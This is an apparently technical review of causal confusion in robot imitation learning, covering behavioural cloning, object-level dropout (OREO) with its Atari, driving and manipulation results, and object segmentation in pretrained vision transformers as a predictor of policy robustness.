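# Object-centric inputs and distractor masking against causal confusion in robot manipulation policies

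## Causal confusion in robot imitation, and what object-centric inputs are meant to fix

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person steers a robot arm through a task dozens of times while cameras and joint sensors record every run, and a neural network then learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The trained network, called a policy, takes the current camera image and joint angles as input and outputs the next movement. The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on the recordings, with the observations as inputs and the person's actions as labels. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, credit the method to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work, while de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace it to a control system that Widrow and Smith described in 1964.

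Given N pairs of an observation $o_i$ and an expert action $a_i$, training searches for the network parameters θ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

The loss falls as the policy assigns more probability to the expert's actions. For continuous arm movements, many systems instead use the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions. Both losses measure how closely the policy matches the recorded actions on the recorded observations, and neither accounts for why the expert took those actions.

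### Origin of the term

De Haan and colleagues identified causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that correlated with the expert's actions in the demonstrations but did not cause them. Their paper mostly calls it "causal misidentification". In their example, a network learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well but is useless on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. An identical network with the dashboard covered drives properly. The paper divides what a policy observes into causes, which influence the expert, and nuisance variables, which correlate with the expert's actions without influencing them.

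The main sign of causal confusion is that a policy performs worse when given more information. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action on the screen in the video game Pong, the cloned policy predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy given the car's past path had better validation perplexity (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but roughly twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38). *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes confused policies as having low supervised loss but poor control. A good score on held-out demonstrations is therefore no evidence that a policy is free of causal confusion.

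Researchers disagree about whether the problem is really causal. Spencer and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning recovers the expert's policy if the policy observes every relevant variable, the demonstrations cover every situation and data are unlimited. They attribute the failures to limited data or to a network that cannot represent the expert, and say feedback makes them worse. For example, if a driving policy brakes by mistake, that braking becomes an input that leads it to brake again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies a policy's repetition of its own last action as a common special case of causal confusion. The argument changes for manipulation on a kitchen counter, however, because the coverage condition can fail completely there.

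### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

*CIVIL*, by Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, gives the example of a robot arm that learns to fetch a coffee cup. In every demonstration, a bowl stands at the same offset from the cup. The person reaches for the cup and ignores the bowl, but the recordings fit a rule of going to the place beside the bowl equally well.

A one-dimensional version makes the point exact. Let c be the cup's position along the counter and b the bowl's, with b = c + d in every demonstration, where d never changes. The expert moves the gripper to c. Now take a family of policies that blend the two rules:

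$$\pi_\lambda(c,b) = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\,(b-d)$$

The policy goes to the cup when λ = 0, and to the place beside the bowl when λ = 1, regardless of where the cup is. On the demonstrations, b − d equals c, so every policy in the family outputs exactly c and has the same training loss. Their losses are also the same on held-out demonstrations from the same counter.

If someone then slides the bowl by a distance Δ and leaves the cup alone, the output becomes c + λΔ. When the bowl moves 20 centimetres, a policy that follows the cup still succeeds, one that follows the bowl closes its gripper 20 centimetres from the cup, and an even blend of the two misses by 10 centimetres. If someone removes the bowl, b has no value, and the movement depends on whatever features the network computes from the empty patch of counter. Dai and colleagues report that the standard methods they tried on the coffee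 task could come to rely on the bowl in this way and fail once it was gone.

Their general argument is the same one in matrix form. If Z is the matrix of all recorded inputs and W* is the expert's true weights, the demonstrated actions are ZW*. When some inputs are exact functions of others, there are nonzero matrices V with ZV = 0, so W* + V reproduces every demonstrated action. Once the correlation changes, the product of the new inputs and V is no longer zero, and the two sets of weights give different actions. Another thousand demonstrations on the same counter would only add rows to Z whose product with V is also zero. The coverage condition of Spencer and colleagues fails here because no recording shows the cup without the bowl beside it.

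The demonstrations do not determine λ, so the value the trained network ends up with depends on something else. In the linear case, with positions measured from their averages, the solution with the smallest weights is λ = ½, so even a mild preference for small weights gives the bowl's position half the weight in the policy. For deep networks, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that training favours simpler patterns and features with larger variance. If so, the policy might well rely more on a large, bright bowl than on a small grey cup.

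On a real table, the bowl's offset from the cup varies slightly. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, analyse this kind of case, where a nuisance variable equals the relevant one plus a little noise. If the offset has standard deviation σ, the blended policy's squared error increases by λ²σ². For a standard deviation of half a centimetre, the increase is at most a quarter of a square centimetre, which ordinary variation in human demonstrations could easily obscure. The recordings therefore provide only weak evidence that the policy should follow the cup rather than the bowl.

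The driver's own braking turned on the brake light, but whoever laid out the counter determined the bowl's position. A causally confused policy can therefore go wrong on its first movement, without any feedback loop.

### Three changes that test different things

Papers on robust manipulation often call every test scene that differs from the demonstrations out-of-distribution, and sometimes report one success rate for all of them. An experimenter might move the bowl relative to the cup, add a kettle, or leave the objects alone and change the lamp or the tablecloth. Only moving the bowl tests causal confusion in the strict sense, because it breaks a correlation present in training. The kettle was absent from the demonstrations and the lamp and tablecloth never changed in them, so the policy had no correlation between these things and the expert's actions to exploit. Adding or changing them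 tests whether unfamiliar input disturbs the features that the policy computes from the image.

Xing and colleagues formalise the strict condition, using u for the factors that determine the correct action and v for all the others. A policy can come to rely on v when u and v are not independent in training, that is, when $p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$. They then deliberately created this dependence in an experiment with a real arm and π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a large policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. In the training demonstrations, one target object and its instruction appeared only from the first camera position, and another object and its instruction appeared only from the second. When they swapped the pairings at test time, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 20% of trials and often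 carried out the task that belonged to the camera position instead of the one in the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and removed the wrong-task behaviour.

In a bookshelf experiment in *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. Tested against the white background that usually went with horizontal pulling, the policy succeeded in 44% of trials, often pulling horizontally and letting the upper book fall. After the researchers filtered the demonstrations to restore the balance, it succeeded in 84%. Each figure rests on 25 trials, but the gap is wide and the mistakes are consistent with the policy relying on background colour.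 Words can also become misleading cues. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes models that had learned to move down in response to the word "red" and went wrong when the red object was at the top. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports more broadly that VLAs succeed often under familiar conditions but rely on inconsequential visual cues under new ones.

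Objects absent from training cause a different kind of error. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers, a widely used cloning method that predicts short sequences of movements) on 100 clean demonstrations for each of two simulated pick-and-place tasks. Success fell from 98.5% and 99.7% in clean scenes to 39.5% and 14.0% when unseen lookalikes of both the object and its container were on the table. With three competing objects of the target's colour, the policy picked up the right object in only 39.2% of runs, but once it had done so, it lifted the object in 93.8% and placed it in 95.5%. It mostly failed at choosing the object rather than moving it. This is close to causal confusion, since the clean demonstrations didn't establish whether colour or shape identified the target. But the lookalikes were absent from training, so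 the policy cannot have learned to rely on them.

Tests that change lighting and texture are less directly about causal confusion. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, varied lighting, surface textures and the number of newly added objects in ten simulated tasks. None of these changes reverses a correlation from the demonstrations, so the results are evidence about how stable the features are but don't show whether a policy relies on the wrong cause.

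This distinction changes how to read some experiments described as showing causal confusion. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ACT to pass a red cube from one arm to the other with six other cubes on the table. When they removed the six cubes, success fell from 89% to 23%, which they attribute to causal confusion. But the six cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration, while the red cube started at a random point in a 20-centimetre square, so the six gave no information about where it was. The network's output may still have depended on them through a fixed offset that disappeared when they were removed, which is a real weakness. But the network had not learned to use them to locate the red cube. Without them, the arm still touched the red cube in 87% of runs, compared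 with 99% before, and most of the loss came later, in lifting and handing over.

### Why remedies work with objects

One remedy for a policy that may depend on the wrong part of its input is to find the right part and discard the rest. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its input variables, then tested subsets in the environment. This search works only if each variable is entirely a cause or entirely a nuisance. When they mixed the variables of a simple control task by a random rotation, reward fell from −137 to −145 for the search using trial runs in the environment and from −140 to −165 for the search using expert queries.

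Camera images are mixed in this way. A given pixel shows the cup in one frame and the bowl in the next, and a feature inside the encoder, the network that turns the image into numbers for the policy, may respond to both. The encoder in Chen and colleagues' experiment outputs 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, which have 2^153,600 possible subsets, while six objects on a counter have only 64. People also move, add and remove whole objects, so the correlations involving an object tend to break together. Chavan and colleagues' stage-by-stage results suggest that a policy can go wrong at the level of whole objects while its movements stay intact.

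Four kinds of object-centric intervention aim to reduce causal confusion. Random dropping, as in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. A policy can also replace its ordinary encoder with a pretrained one whose features already separate objects. Slot methods divide the scene among a fixed number of feature vectors that compete to represent its parts. Masking blanks out everything except chosen objects before the policy receives the image.

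Separating the objects is not enough for a policy to determine which ones matter. In the cup-and-bowl calculation, the policy had perfect coordinates for both objects, yet every value of λ still fitted the demonstrations. The policy needs extra information from more varied demonstrations, trials in the environment, or a person who marks the objects that matter, as Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues (2024) propose in *RECON*. Some nuisance variables are also not objects, such as the camera position and background colour in the two real-robot tests above.

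A task-relevant object is any object whose state should change the correct action, even if the robot never grasps it. Dai and colleagues mention the light on the coffee machine, the colour of a traffic signal and the speed of a moving obstacle. In the experiment of Agia and colleagues, the robot never grasps the book lying on top, but that book determines which way to pull. Parekh and colleagues treat clutter as irrelevant only if it does not get in the way of the grasp. Relevance can also shift within a single run. In the tasks of Chavan and colleagues, it shifts from the object while the arm picks it up to the container while the arm puts the object down.

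## Dropping whole objects at random during training

Suppose the bowl disappeared from half of the training images in the coffee-cup task. A policy that used the bowl to locate the cup would lack that cue half the time, and training would push it to use the cup as well. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by Jongjin Park, Younggyo Seo and colleagues, builds a training method called OREO on this idea. OREO randomly hides objects in the features that the policy receives during training, but hides nothing at test time. It needs no new recordings, and nobody has to specify which objects matter.

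### From image to mask

OREO needs to group the parts of an image so that it can hide an object as a whole. Park and colleagues get these groups from a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses each image into a grid of codes and then rebuilds the image from the codes alone. They train it on the demonstration images, without the actions.

The VQ-VAE's encoder g turns an image $s_t$ into L feature vectors, $h_{t,1}$ to $h_{t,L}$, one for each cell of a grid. For the 84 × 84 pixel game screens in the main experiments, three layers each halve the resolution, which leaves a grid of roughly ten by ten cells. The network also learns a codebook of K = 512 vectors, $e_1$ to $e_K$, and replaces each cell's vector with the nearest one in the codebook:

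$$q(t,i) = \arg\min_{k} \lVert h_{t,i} - e_k \rVert_2$$

A decoder d then reconstructs the image from the chosen codes, which together form $e_t$. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{VQ-VAE}} = \lVert s_t - d(e_t)\rVert^2 + \lVert \text{sg}[h_t] - e_t\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert \text{sg}[e_t] - h_t\rVert^2$$

where sg means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second moves the codes towards the encoder's outputs, and the third, with β = 0.25, keeps those outputs from wandering away from the codes. Since the same 512 codes have to serve for every image, cells that look alike tend to receive the same code. In the game Pong, for example, the cells that contain paddles end up with the same or similar codes.

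The second stage trains the policy. For each image, OREO draws one random bit $m_k$ per code, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Every cell takes the bit of its own code:

$$M_t = (m_{q(t,1)}, m_{q(t,2)}, \ldots, m_{q(t,L)})$$

A second encoder f, which starts as a copy of g and keeps learning, computes the features that the policy uses. The mask sets the features of every dropped cell to zero, and the policy π learns to predict the expert's action $a_t$ from what remains. With the rescaling written in, the loss is

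$$L_{\text{OREO}} = -\log \pi\!\left(a_t \,\Big|\, \frac{f(s_t)\odot M_t}{1-p}\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies all the features in a cell by that cell's bit. The default is p = 0.5, so the surviving features double in size. This keeps their average size the same as at test time, when no mask applies. Park and colleagues draw five masks per image, which they found slightly better than one. On a dataset of 50,000 images, training took six hours on one graphics processor, compared with three for plain cloning, because of the extra network.

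### What dropping does to a nuisance variable

A hypothetical linear example shows what the masks can and cannot achieve. Let c be the correct action, with mean zero and variance one. The policy receives the cause as c and a nuisance variable as 10c, so the two are perfectly correlated. Its output is $w_1 c + w_2 \cdot 10c$. Let A = w₁ and B = 10w₂ be the contributions of the cause and the nuisance.

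Every policy with A + B = 1 reproduces the demonstrations exactly. The one with the smallest weights has w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101, so A is about 0.01 and B is about 0.99. This policy gets 99% of its action from the nuisance because a larger signal needs less weight to produce the same effect.

Now give each signal its own keep-or-drop bit and rescale as OREO does. The expected squared error becomes

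$$E = (1-A-B)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\left(A^2 + B^2\right)$$

The second term arises because the signals appear and disappear at random. Minimising E gives A = B = (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is 1/3 each at p = 0.5. The tenfold difference in size no longer matters because the penalty depends on each signal's contribution to the action rather than on its weight.

The nuisance's share of the output therefore falls from 99% to half. If someone moves the nuisance so that it points to an action Δ away from the correct one, the output shifts by Δ/3 instead of 0.99Δ. That is a large improvement, but the output still depends on the nuisance as much as on the cause. Raising p doesn't change this balance (at p = 0.75 each contributes 1/5), and adding nuisance objects makes it worse. With five nuisance objects beside the cause, all perfectly correlated with it, each of the six contributes 1/7, so the cause supplies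 only a sixth of the output.

The two contributions also add up to 2/3, so the policy undershoots even when nothing has changed. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that penalties on a policy's overall sensitivity weaken its response to the target object as well as to clutter. The second term of E is such a penalty. A gripper that covers only two-thirds of the distance misses the cup, whereas a uniformly weaker response may make no difference in a video game, where the policy presses one of a few buttons.

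Dropping objects can even make a policy depend on a nuisance signal that plain cloning would ignore. Suppose the nuisance signal equals the cause c plus independent noise with the same variance as c. With unlimited data, plain cloning gives this signal no weight, since the cause alone predicts the action perfectly. With object dropout at p = 0.5, the best contributions are 3/7 for the cause and 1/7 for the nuisance signal. The nuisance signal contributes because the mask hides the cause half the time, and the noisy signal can then help predict the action.

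A deep network has more freedom than this linear policy. It could learn to use the cup when the mask hides the bowl and the bowl when the mask hides the cup, without undershooting in either case. But the cup and bowl agree in every demonstration, so masking still doesn't determine which one the policy follows when both are visible. Masking does give the policy practice at acting without the bowl, though not with the bowl in the wrong place. This practice should help if someone takes the bowl away, although a bare patch of counter produces its own features rather than the zeros the policy saw in training.

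### The Pong scoreboard and 27 Atari games

Park and colleagues first show that a policy trained by plain cloning can depend on an incidental detail, such as the scoreboard in Pong, where final scores run from −21 to 21. A policy they cloned from ordinary screens scored 3.1 on ordinary screens and −15.6 when they blanked out the scoreboard. A policy they cloned from screens without the scoreboard played far better under both conditions, scoring 16.6 without it and 15.9 with it. All scores are averages over four runs.

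The main test used the same nuisance variable as de Haan and colleagues, the player's previous action printed on the screen. The demonstrations were 20 or 50 games for each of 27 Atari titles, all recorded late in the training of a game-playing program. Scores are human-normalised, so random play counts as 0% and a human reference player as 100%.

The comparison includes several methods that hide or disturb the input without regard to objects. Dropout zeroes individual features, DropBlock zeroes square blocks of neighbouring cells, Cutout blanks a random square of the image, and RandomShift moves the whole image by a few pixels. "Masked β-VAE features" is a reimplementation of de Haan and colleagues' method, without its search in the environment.

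| Method | Mean, action printed | Median, action printed | Mean, ordinary screen | Median, ordinary screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% | 82.0% | 46.7% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% | 91.5% | 53.3% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 49.8% | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| Cutout | 69.5% | 42.0% | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| RandomShift | 88.1% | 47.6% | 91.7% | 47.3% |
| Masked β-VAE features | 71.7% | 36.2% | 85.4% | 36.8% |
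| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% | 114.9% | 53.6% |

With the action printed, OREO beat plain cloning in 25 of the 27 games and DropBlock in 21. However, its mean score is about twice its median because a few games with very high scores pull the mean up. Its median is only 1.4 points higher than DropBlock's, so the improvement in a typical game is much smaller than the means suggest.

Comparing the two halves of the table also tests more directly whether OREO protects a policy from the printed action. Adding the number lowered plain cloning's mean score by 8.8 points and OREO's by 9.3, though OREO lost a slightly smaller share of its original score (8% against 11%). OREO's lead over plain cloning was 32.9 points on ordinary screens and 32.4 points with the number. One would expect a wider lead with the number if OREO worked mainly by making the policy depend less on it. RandomShift, which doesn't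 use objects, lost only 3.6 points.

Park and colleagues attribute OREO's gain on ordinary screens to a reduction in naturally occurring causal confusion, such as that caused by the Pong scoreboard. This seems right for Pong, where OREO scored 12.5 on ordinary screens and plain cloning scored 3.7. OREO therefore recovered about 70% of what blanking the scoreboard by hand achieves. In the other games, the gain could instead come from general protection against overfitting, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is correct.

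Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people playing 15 Atari games and ran OREO as a baseline for a method that uses the players' eye movements. OREO improved on plain cloning by an average of 13.0% on ordinary screens (median 9.9%) and 11.3% on screens with the previous action printed on them (median 7.0%). Adding this nuisance variable again did not increase OREO's lead. Adding the eye-movement data to OREO raised its average improvement on the printed screens to 29.3%.

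In the original printed-action test, OREO lost to plain cloning in two games, Asterix (180.8 against 292.2) and Breakout (4.2 against 5.7). The Asterix scores varied so much between runs that the loss may be chance, and OREO came out ahead in that game in the experiments of Banayeeanzade and colleagues. The Breakout loss is less likely to be chance, because OREO trailed plain cloning there in all four comparisons across the two papers. Hiding the ball during training does not easily explain it, since Pong depends on a ball just as much and OREO gained 11 points in that game. In a third game, DemonAttack, OREO scored zero in all eight runs on the ordinary screens, against 238.8 for plain cloning. It scored 224.5 with the action printed, so the zeros look more like a training failure than a consequence of hiding objects.

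### Smaller pieces, fixed features and a search for the right mask

The linear example helps explain why it matters to drop all of an object's cells together. Suppose the nuisance fills nine grid cells and the cause fills one. If every cell has its own bit, as in ordinary Dropout, each of the ten cells contributes 1/11 at p = 0.5, so the nuisance has nine times the influence of the cause. Using one bit per object brings both back to 1/3. DropBlock falls in between, since a block may cover a small object completely but is placed without regard to object boundaries. Park and colleagues found a corresponding order when they tested eight games with 5 to 50 demonstrations per game. DropBlock and OREO consistently beat Dropout, and OREO was best except with five demonstrations, which they attribute to the instability of a VQ-VAE trained on so few images.

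The codes themselves make a poor input for a policy. When Park and colleagues trained policies on the frozen VQ-VAE features in those eight games, the mean score was 41.3%, compared with 70.8% for plain cloning on images. Adding DropBlock to the frozen features raised it to 53.0%, while OREO, whose encoder continues to learn, reached 100.1%. In Enduro, a racing game, the frozen features scored 154.6 and OREO 522.8. Park and colleagues explain that features trained for reconstruction lack the fine detail needed to choose actions. OREO therefore uses the codes only to decide what to hide. The comparison lacks a useful control, DropBlock on an encoder that starts from the VQ-VAE and keeps learning, so one cannot tell how much of OREO's advantage comes from starting with the VQ-VAE and how much from dropping by code.

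De Haan and colleagues also mask features at random in training, but only to prepare for their search for the best subset. OREO skips the search and masks nothing at test time. When Park and colleagues reimplemented the search, 100 episodes of trials improved its masks slightly, but OREO still did better in most of the six games they tried. This is weak evidence against searching, because the public code covered only a simple control task, the reimplemented features predicted actions no better than chance until Park and colleagues added action prediction to their training, and the search had poorly separated variables to choose from. Even without a search, the masked β-VAE features beat OREO by 643.2 to 180.8 in Asterix and by 653.5 to 493.9 in BankHeist.

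Another alternative is to compress the features until only what helps predict the action remains. Park and colleagues tested one such method, DropBottleneck, in four games. It beat OREO in CrazyClimber but did worse in the other three. They point out that a nuisance variable helps predict the expert's action, so a filter that keeps predictive information can keep it too.

OREO also does not stop policies from doing worse with more information, which is the characteristic symptom of causal confusion. In another experiment on the same eight games, Park and colleagues gave the policies the last four frames instead of one, hiding the same codes in all four. The extra frames contain useful information about motion, but they also make past actions easier to infer. The mean fell from 70.8% to 62.3% for plain cloning and from 100.1% to 87.4% for OREO.

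The default settings were not the best. Scores rose as p increased from 0.25 to 0.75, and a codebook could be too small or too large. Choosing these values for a robot would be difficult and require trial runs, because in Pong with the action printed, accuracy on held-out demonstrations did not track the score.

### Whether a code is an object

The VQ-VAE groups cells by whatever helps rebuild the image, mostly their appearance, and nothing in its training refers to objects. The evidence that the groups correspond to objects is a set of images from eight games, in which cells showing the same kind of thing have the same or similar codes. Atari graphics suit this approach because a paddle or a carrot looks much the same in every frame.

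Separate objects can share a code. In Pong, the player controls only one of the two paddles, yet a shared bit hides both at once. Two identical mugs on a kitchen counter would probably share codes too, even if the task involved only one of them. Hiding them together does not train a policy to tell them apart.

The second mismatch is that one object can have several codes. Even similar codes are separate codebook entries, each with its own bit. A ceramic bowl under a lamp, with a bright rim, a shaded inside and perhaps a pattern, might take up four codes. At p = 0.5, the mask would then hide the whole bowl in only one of 16 training views. In the linear example, a nuisance with four codes contributes 4/6 and a cause with one code contributes 1/6. A large, varied object thus regains most of the advantage that object dropout was meant to remove. This could be one reason the largest codebook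 was not the best.

Park and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that OREO does not infer cause and effect. They argue that attending to all objects is a reasonable aim while the discovery of causal variables in images remains unsolved. In their feature maps for Enduro, the plain policy's activity is concentrated around the player's car and the scoreboard, while OREO's extends to the approaching cars. Attending to everything helps in this case because the plain policy overlooked the traffic. The bowl beside the cup poses the opposite problem, because there the policy should ignore something.

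### Driving and robot arms

In CARLA, a driving simulator, Park and colleagues trained policies on 150 demonstrations and tested them on 25 routes for each of four tasks. OREO had the highest success rate in all four. On straight roads it reached 87.0%, compared with 75.0% for plain cloning and 82.0% for Dropout. In the same order, the rates were 70.0%, 43.0% and 59.0% on routes with one turn, 35.7%, 16.9% and 30.4% on full navigation, and 30.0%, 18.0% and 26.0% with moving obstacles. The navigation scores for OREO and Dropout varied by about ten points between runs, so the gap between those two is uncertain. DropBlock, which came second in Atari, was no better than plain cloning on straight roads. They did not add a nuisance variable or break a known correlation, so the results do not show why driving improved.

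The original paper mentions robotic manipulation as a possible use of OREO but does not test it. *VIOLA* (Zhu, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) tests OREO on simulated manipulation tasks as a baseline for its own object-based policy. It evaluates each method from 100 starting arrangements with three random seeds, first under the demonstration conditions and then with three changes. The table gives success rates for two of the three tasks.

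| Test condition | Sorting, plain cloning | Sorting, OREO | Stacking, plain cloning | Stacking, OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 25.1% | 38.7% | 14.9% | 13.3% |
| New object placements | 1.9% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Distractors added | 14.5% | 26.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Camera moved slightly | 6.1% | 16.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

OREO clearly helped with sorting but not with stacking. In the third task, a long kitchen sequence, both methods scored 0.0% under every condition. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning object codes without supervision does not consistently improve on simple cloning. Even in sorting, the gain was 13.6 points under the original conditions and 11.5 with distractors. As in the Atari games, OREO improved the policy overall but did not make it noticeably more resistant to the added disturbance. The distractor score varied by 11.4 points between seeds.

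These numbers may understate OREO's performance on a robot arm. The OREO and plain cloning policies saw only the current observation, and both were weak at these tasks from the start. Zhu and colleagues also describe OREO as learning a policy on top of the discrete codes. If they built it that way, their version was close to the frozen-feature version that did worse than plain cloning in the Atari games.

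Their distractor test added objects but broke no correlation from the demonstrations, so it did not test the linear example's prediction that a policy trained with OREO will still partly follow a nuisance variable. There are no comparable figures for physical arms. Zhu and colleagues used a different baseline in their real-robot trials. *AutoFocus-IL*, by Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, cites OREO as earlier work on causal confusion, but on a real arm it compares its method only with plain cloning.

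## Object segmentation in pretrained image encoders as a predictor of robustness

OREO learns its groups of cells from the demonstration images alone, and those groups follow appearance more closely than object boundaries. Many robot policies instead start from an encoder already trained on a million or more photographs. Some of these encoders separate objects from their background, even though they were trained without object masks. Burns and colleagues found that, among vision transformers, this ability predicts which encoders keep a policy working when the scene changes. If they are right, a robot builder could choose an encoder using a single number computed on ordinary photographs, before training any policy.

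### How a transformer can come to outline objects

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image gives a grid of 14 × 14 = 196. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds one more vector, the [CLS] token, which belongs to no patch and serves as a summary of the whole image. In each attention layer, this token gathers information from the patches. Leaving out its attention to itself, the result is

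$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where the network computes the query q from the [CLS] token, and the key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ from patch i. The number d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, and laid out on the grid they form an attention map. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own map.

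Whether the map follows objects depends on how the network was trained. Burns and colleagues attribute the effect in DINO, which trains without labels, to its loss and heavy alteration of the training images. DINO crops and recolours a photograph in different ways and trains the network to give the versions matching summaries. The outlines plausibly arise because a dog appears in most crops of its photograph while the grass around it varies, so the network can best match the summaries by having the [CLS] token draw on the dog's patches. Masked autoencoding, also label-free, hides many of the patches and trains the network to reconstruct them. Errors on grass then count as much as errors on the dog, and the loss sets no target for the [CLS] token.

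The formula also suggests why outlines might help a robot. Suppose a policy takes z as input and a new tablecloth changes the values $v_i$ of the background patches. If the attention weights stay the same, z changes by the sum of $\alpha_i \Delta v_i$ over those patches. If a cup covers 20 of the image's 196 patches, an encoder that spreads its attention evenly puts 176/196, or 90%, of the weight on the background. The same tablecloth would change z about a ninth as much with an encoder that concentrates on the cup and puts only 10% of the weight on the background.

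### Scoring the attention map

Burns and colleagues take the [CLS] attention map from the last attention block, average it over the heads and enlarge it to the size of the image. A fixed transformation then turns it into a yes-or-no mask. They compare this mask with the true object masks in the validation set of PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs of things such as animals, vehicles and furniture. The measure of agreement is the Jaccard index,

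$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where A is the region from the attention map and B is the true mask. Its average over the photographs is the encoder's segmentation score.

Suppose a cup covers 20 of the 196 patches. If the attention region has 24 patches and 16 of them lie on the cup, the union has 20 + 24 − 16 = 28 patches and the index is 16/28 = 0.57. If the region moves towards a box of sugar until only six of its 24 patches lie on the cup, the index falls to 6/38 = 0.16. A region that covers the whole image scores 20/196 = 0.10. A region that is too small also scores low. Four patches that exactly cover the handle score 4/20 = 0.20, even if the handle is all the gripper needs.

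Computing the score requires no robot images, demonstrations or further training. For the same reason, it contains no information about the robot's task.

### Fifteen frozen encoders in changed scenes

The experiment compared 15 pretrained encoders. Ten were ViTs and five were ResNets, an older type of network that processes images with layers of local filters. Four of the 15 came from research on robot manipulation or control: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP, all trained largely on video of people handling objects.

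| Pretraining | Encoders | Alterations to training images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet photographs | 1 ViT, 1 ResNet | Cropping, flipping |
| Labelled ImageNet with altered textures | 1 ViT | Cropping, flipping |
| DINO | 1 ViT, 1 ResNet | Cropping, colour changes, blur |
| DINOv2 | 1 ViT | Cropping, colour changes, blur |
| MoCo-v3 (matches altered views of a photograph) | 2 ViTs, 1 ResNet | Colour changes, flipping, blur |
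| Masked autoencoding on ImageNet | 1 ViT | Resizing, cropping |
| MVP (masked autoencoding, mostly on human video) | 2 ViTs | None |
| R3M and VIP (human video) | 2 ResNets | Cropping |
| CLIP (photographs with captions) | 1 ViT | Cropping |

For every task, Burns and colleagues froze the encoder and used behavioural cloning to train a two-layer network on its features and the robot's joint readings. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations with a squared-distance loss. Five tasks came from the simulated kitchen FrankaKitchen: opening a microwave, sliding one cabinet open, pulling another open, turning a knob and switching on a light. The other five came from the tabletop simulator Meta-World: fitting a ring onto a peg, moving an object between bins, pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering a nail. Each task was run with two camera angles and three random seeds, which gave 60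 policies per encoder and 900 in all.

They then tested every policy, without further training, in the original scene and in ten changed scenes. Three of these added household objects (one, three or nine), and the other seven altered lighting or surface textures. The 9,000 simulated evaluations they report come from the ten changed scenes.

The four encoders designed for robots did well in familiar scenes, where R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard ones, but the best of the four ranked only seventh of the 15 in changed scenes. The smaller MVP's average success fell from 39.86% to 6.63%. The DINO ViT was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, compared with R3M's 4.3 million video frames, but it generalised better than R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of change except distractors in Meta-World. Six of the seven best encoders in changed scenes were ViTs.

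Burns and colleagues compared four possible predictors of success in changed scenes. Models with higher in-distribution success tended to do better in changed scenes, but there were large exceptions such as MVP. Among ViTs, ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor, and so was shape bias, which is how often a network classifies an image by shape when shape and texture conflict. The segmentation score had a strong positive correlation with success in changed scenes across the ten ViTs, both in R² (the share of variance that a straight line explains) and in Spearman's rank correlation (which compares only the order).

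The distractor results are more surprising than the rest, because the ViTs with the highest segmentation scores kept the highest success as the number of objects grew. An encoder that outlines objects well might attend to a new kettle as readily as to the cup. If the two are the same size and share the attention equally, the kettle gets half the weight, whereas attention spread evenly over the whole image would give it only about 10%. Burns and colleagues considered a similar objection, that their score might predict less well when the change is a new object, but found the opposite when they counted distractors separately. In an example they illustrate, distractors reduced accuracy by 37% with an encoder that segments objects and by 85% with MVP, whose attention drifted to a box of sugar.

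In a second example on Burns and colleagues' project page, a policy using MoCo-v3 succeeded in six of ten changed scenes and one using MVP succeeded in three. Even with a high-scoring encoder, then, the policy failed in four scenes.

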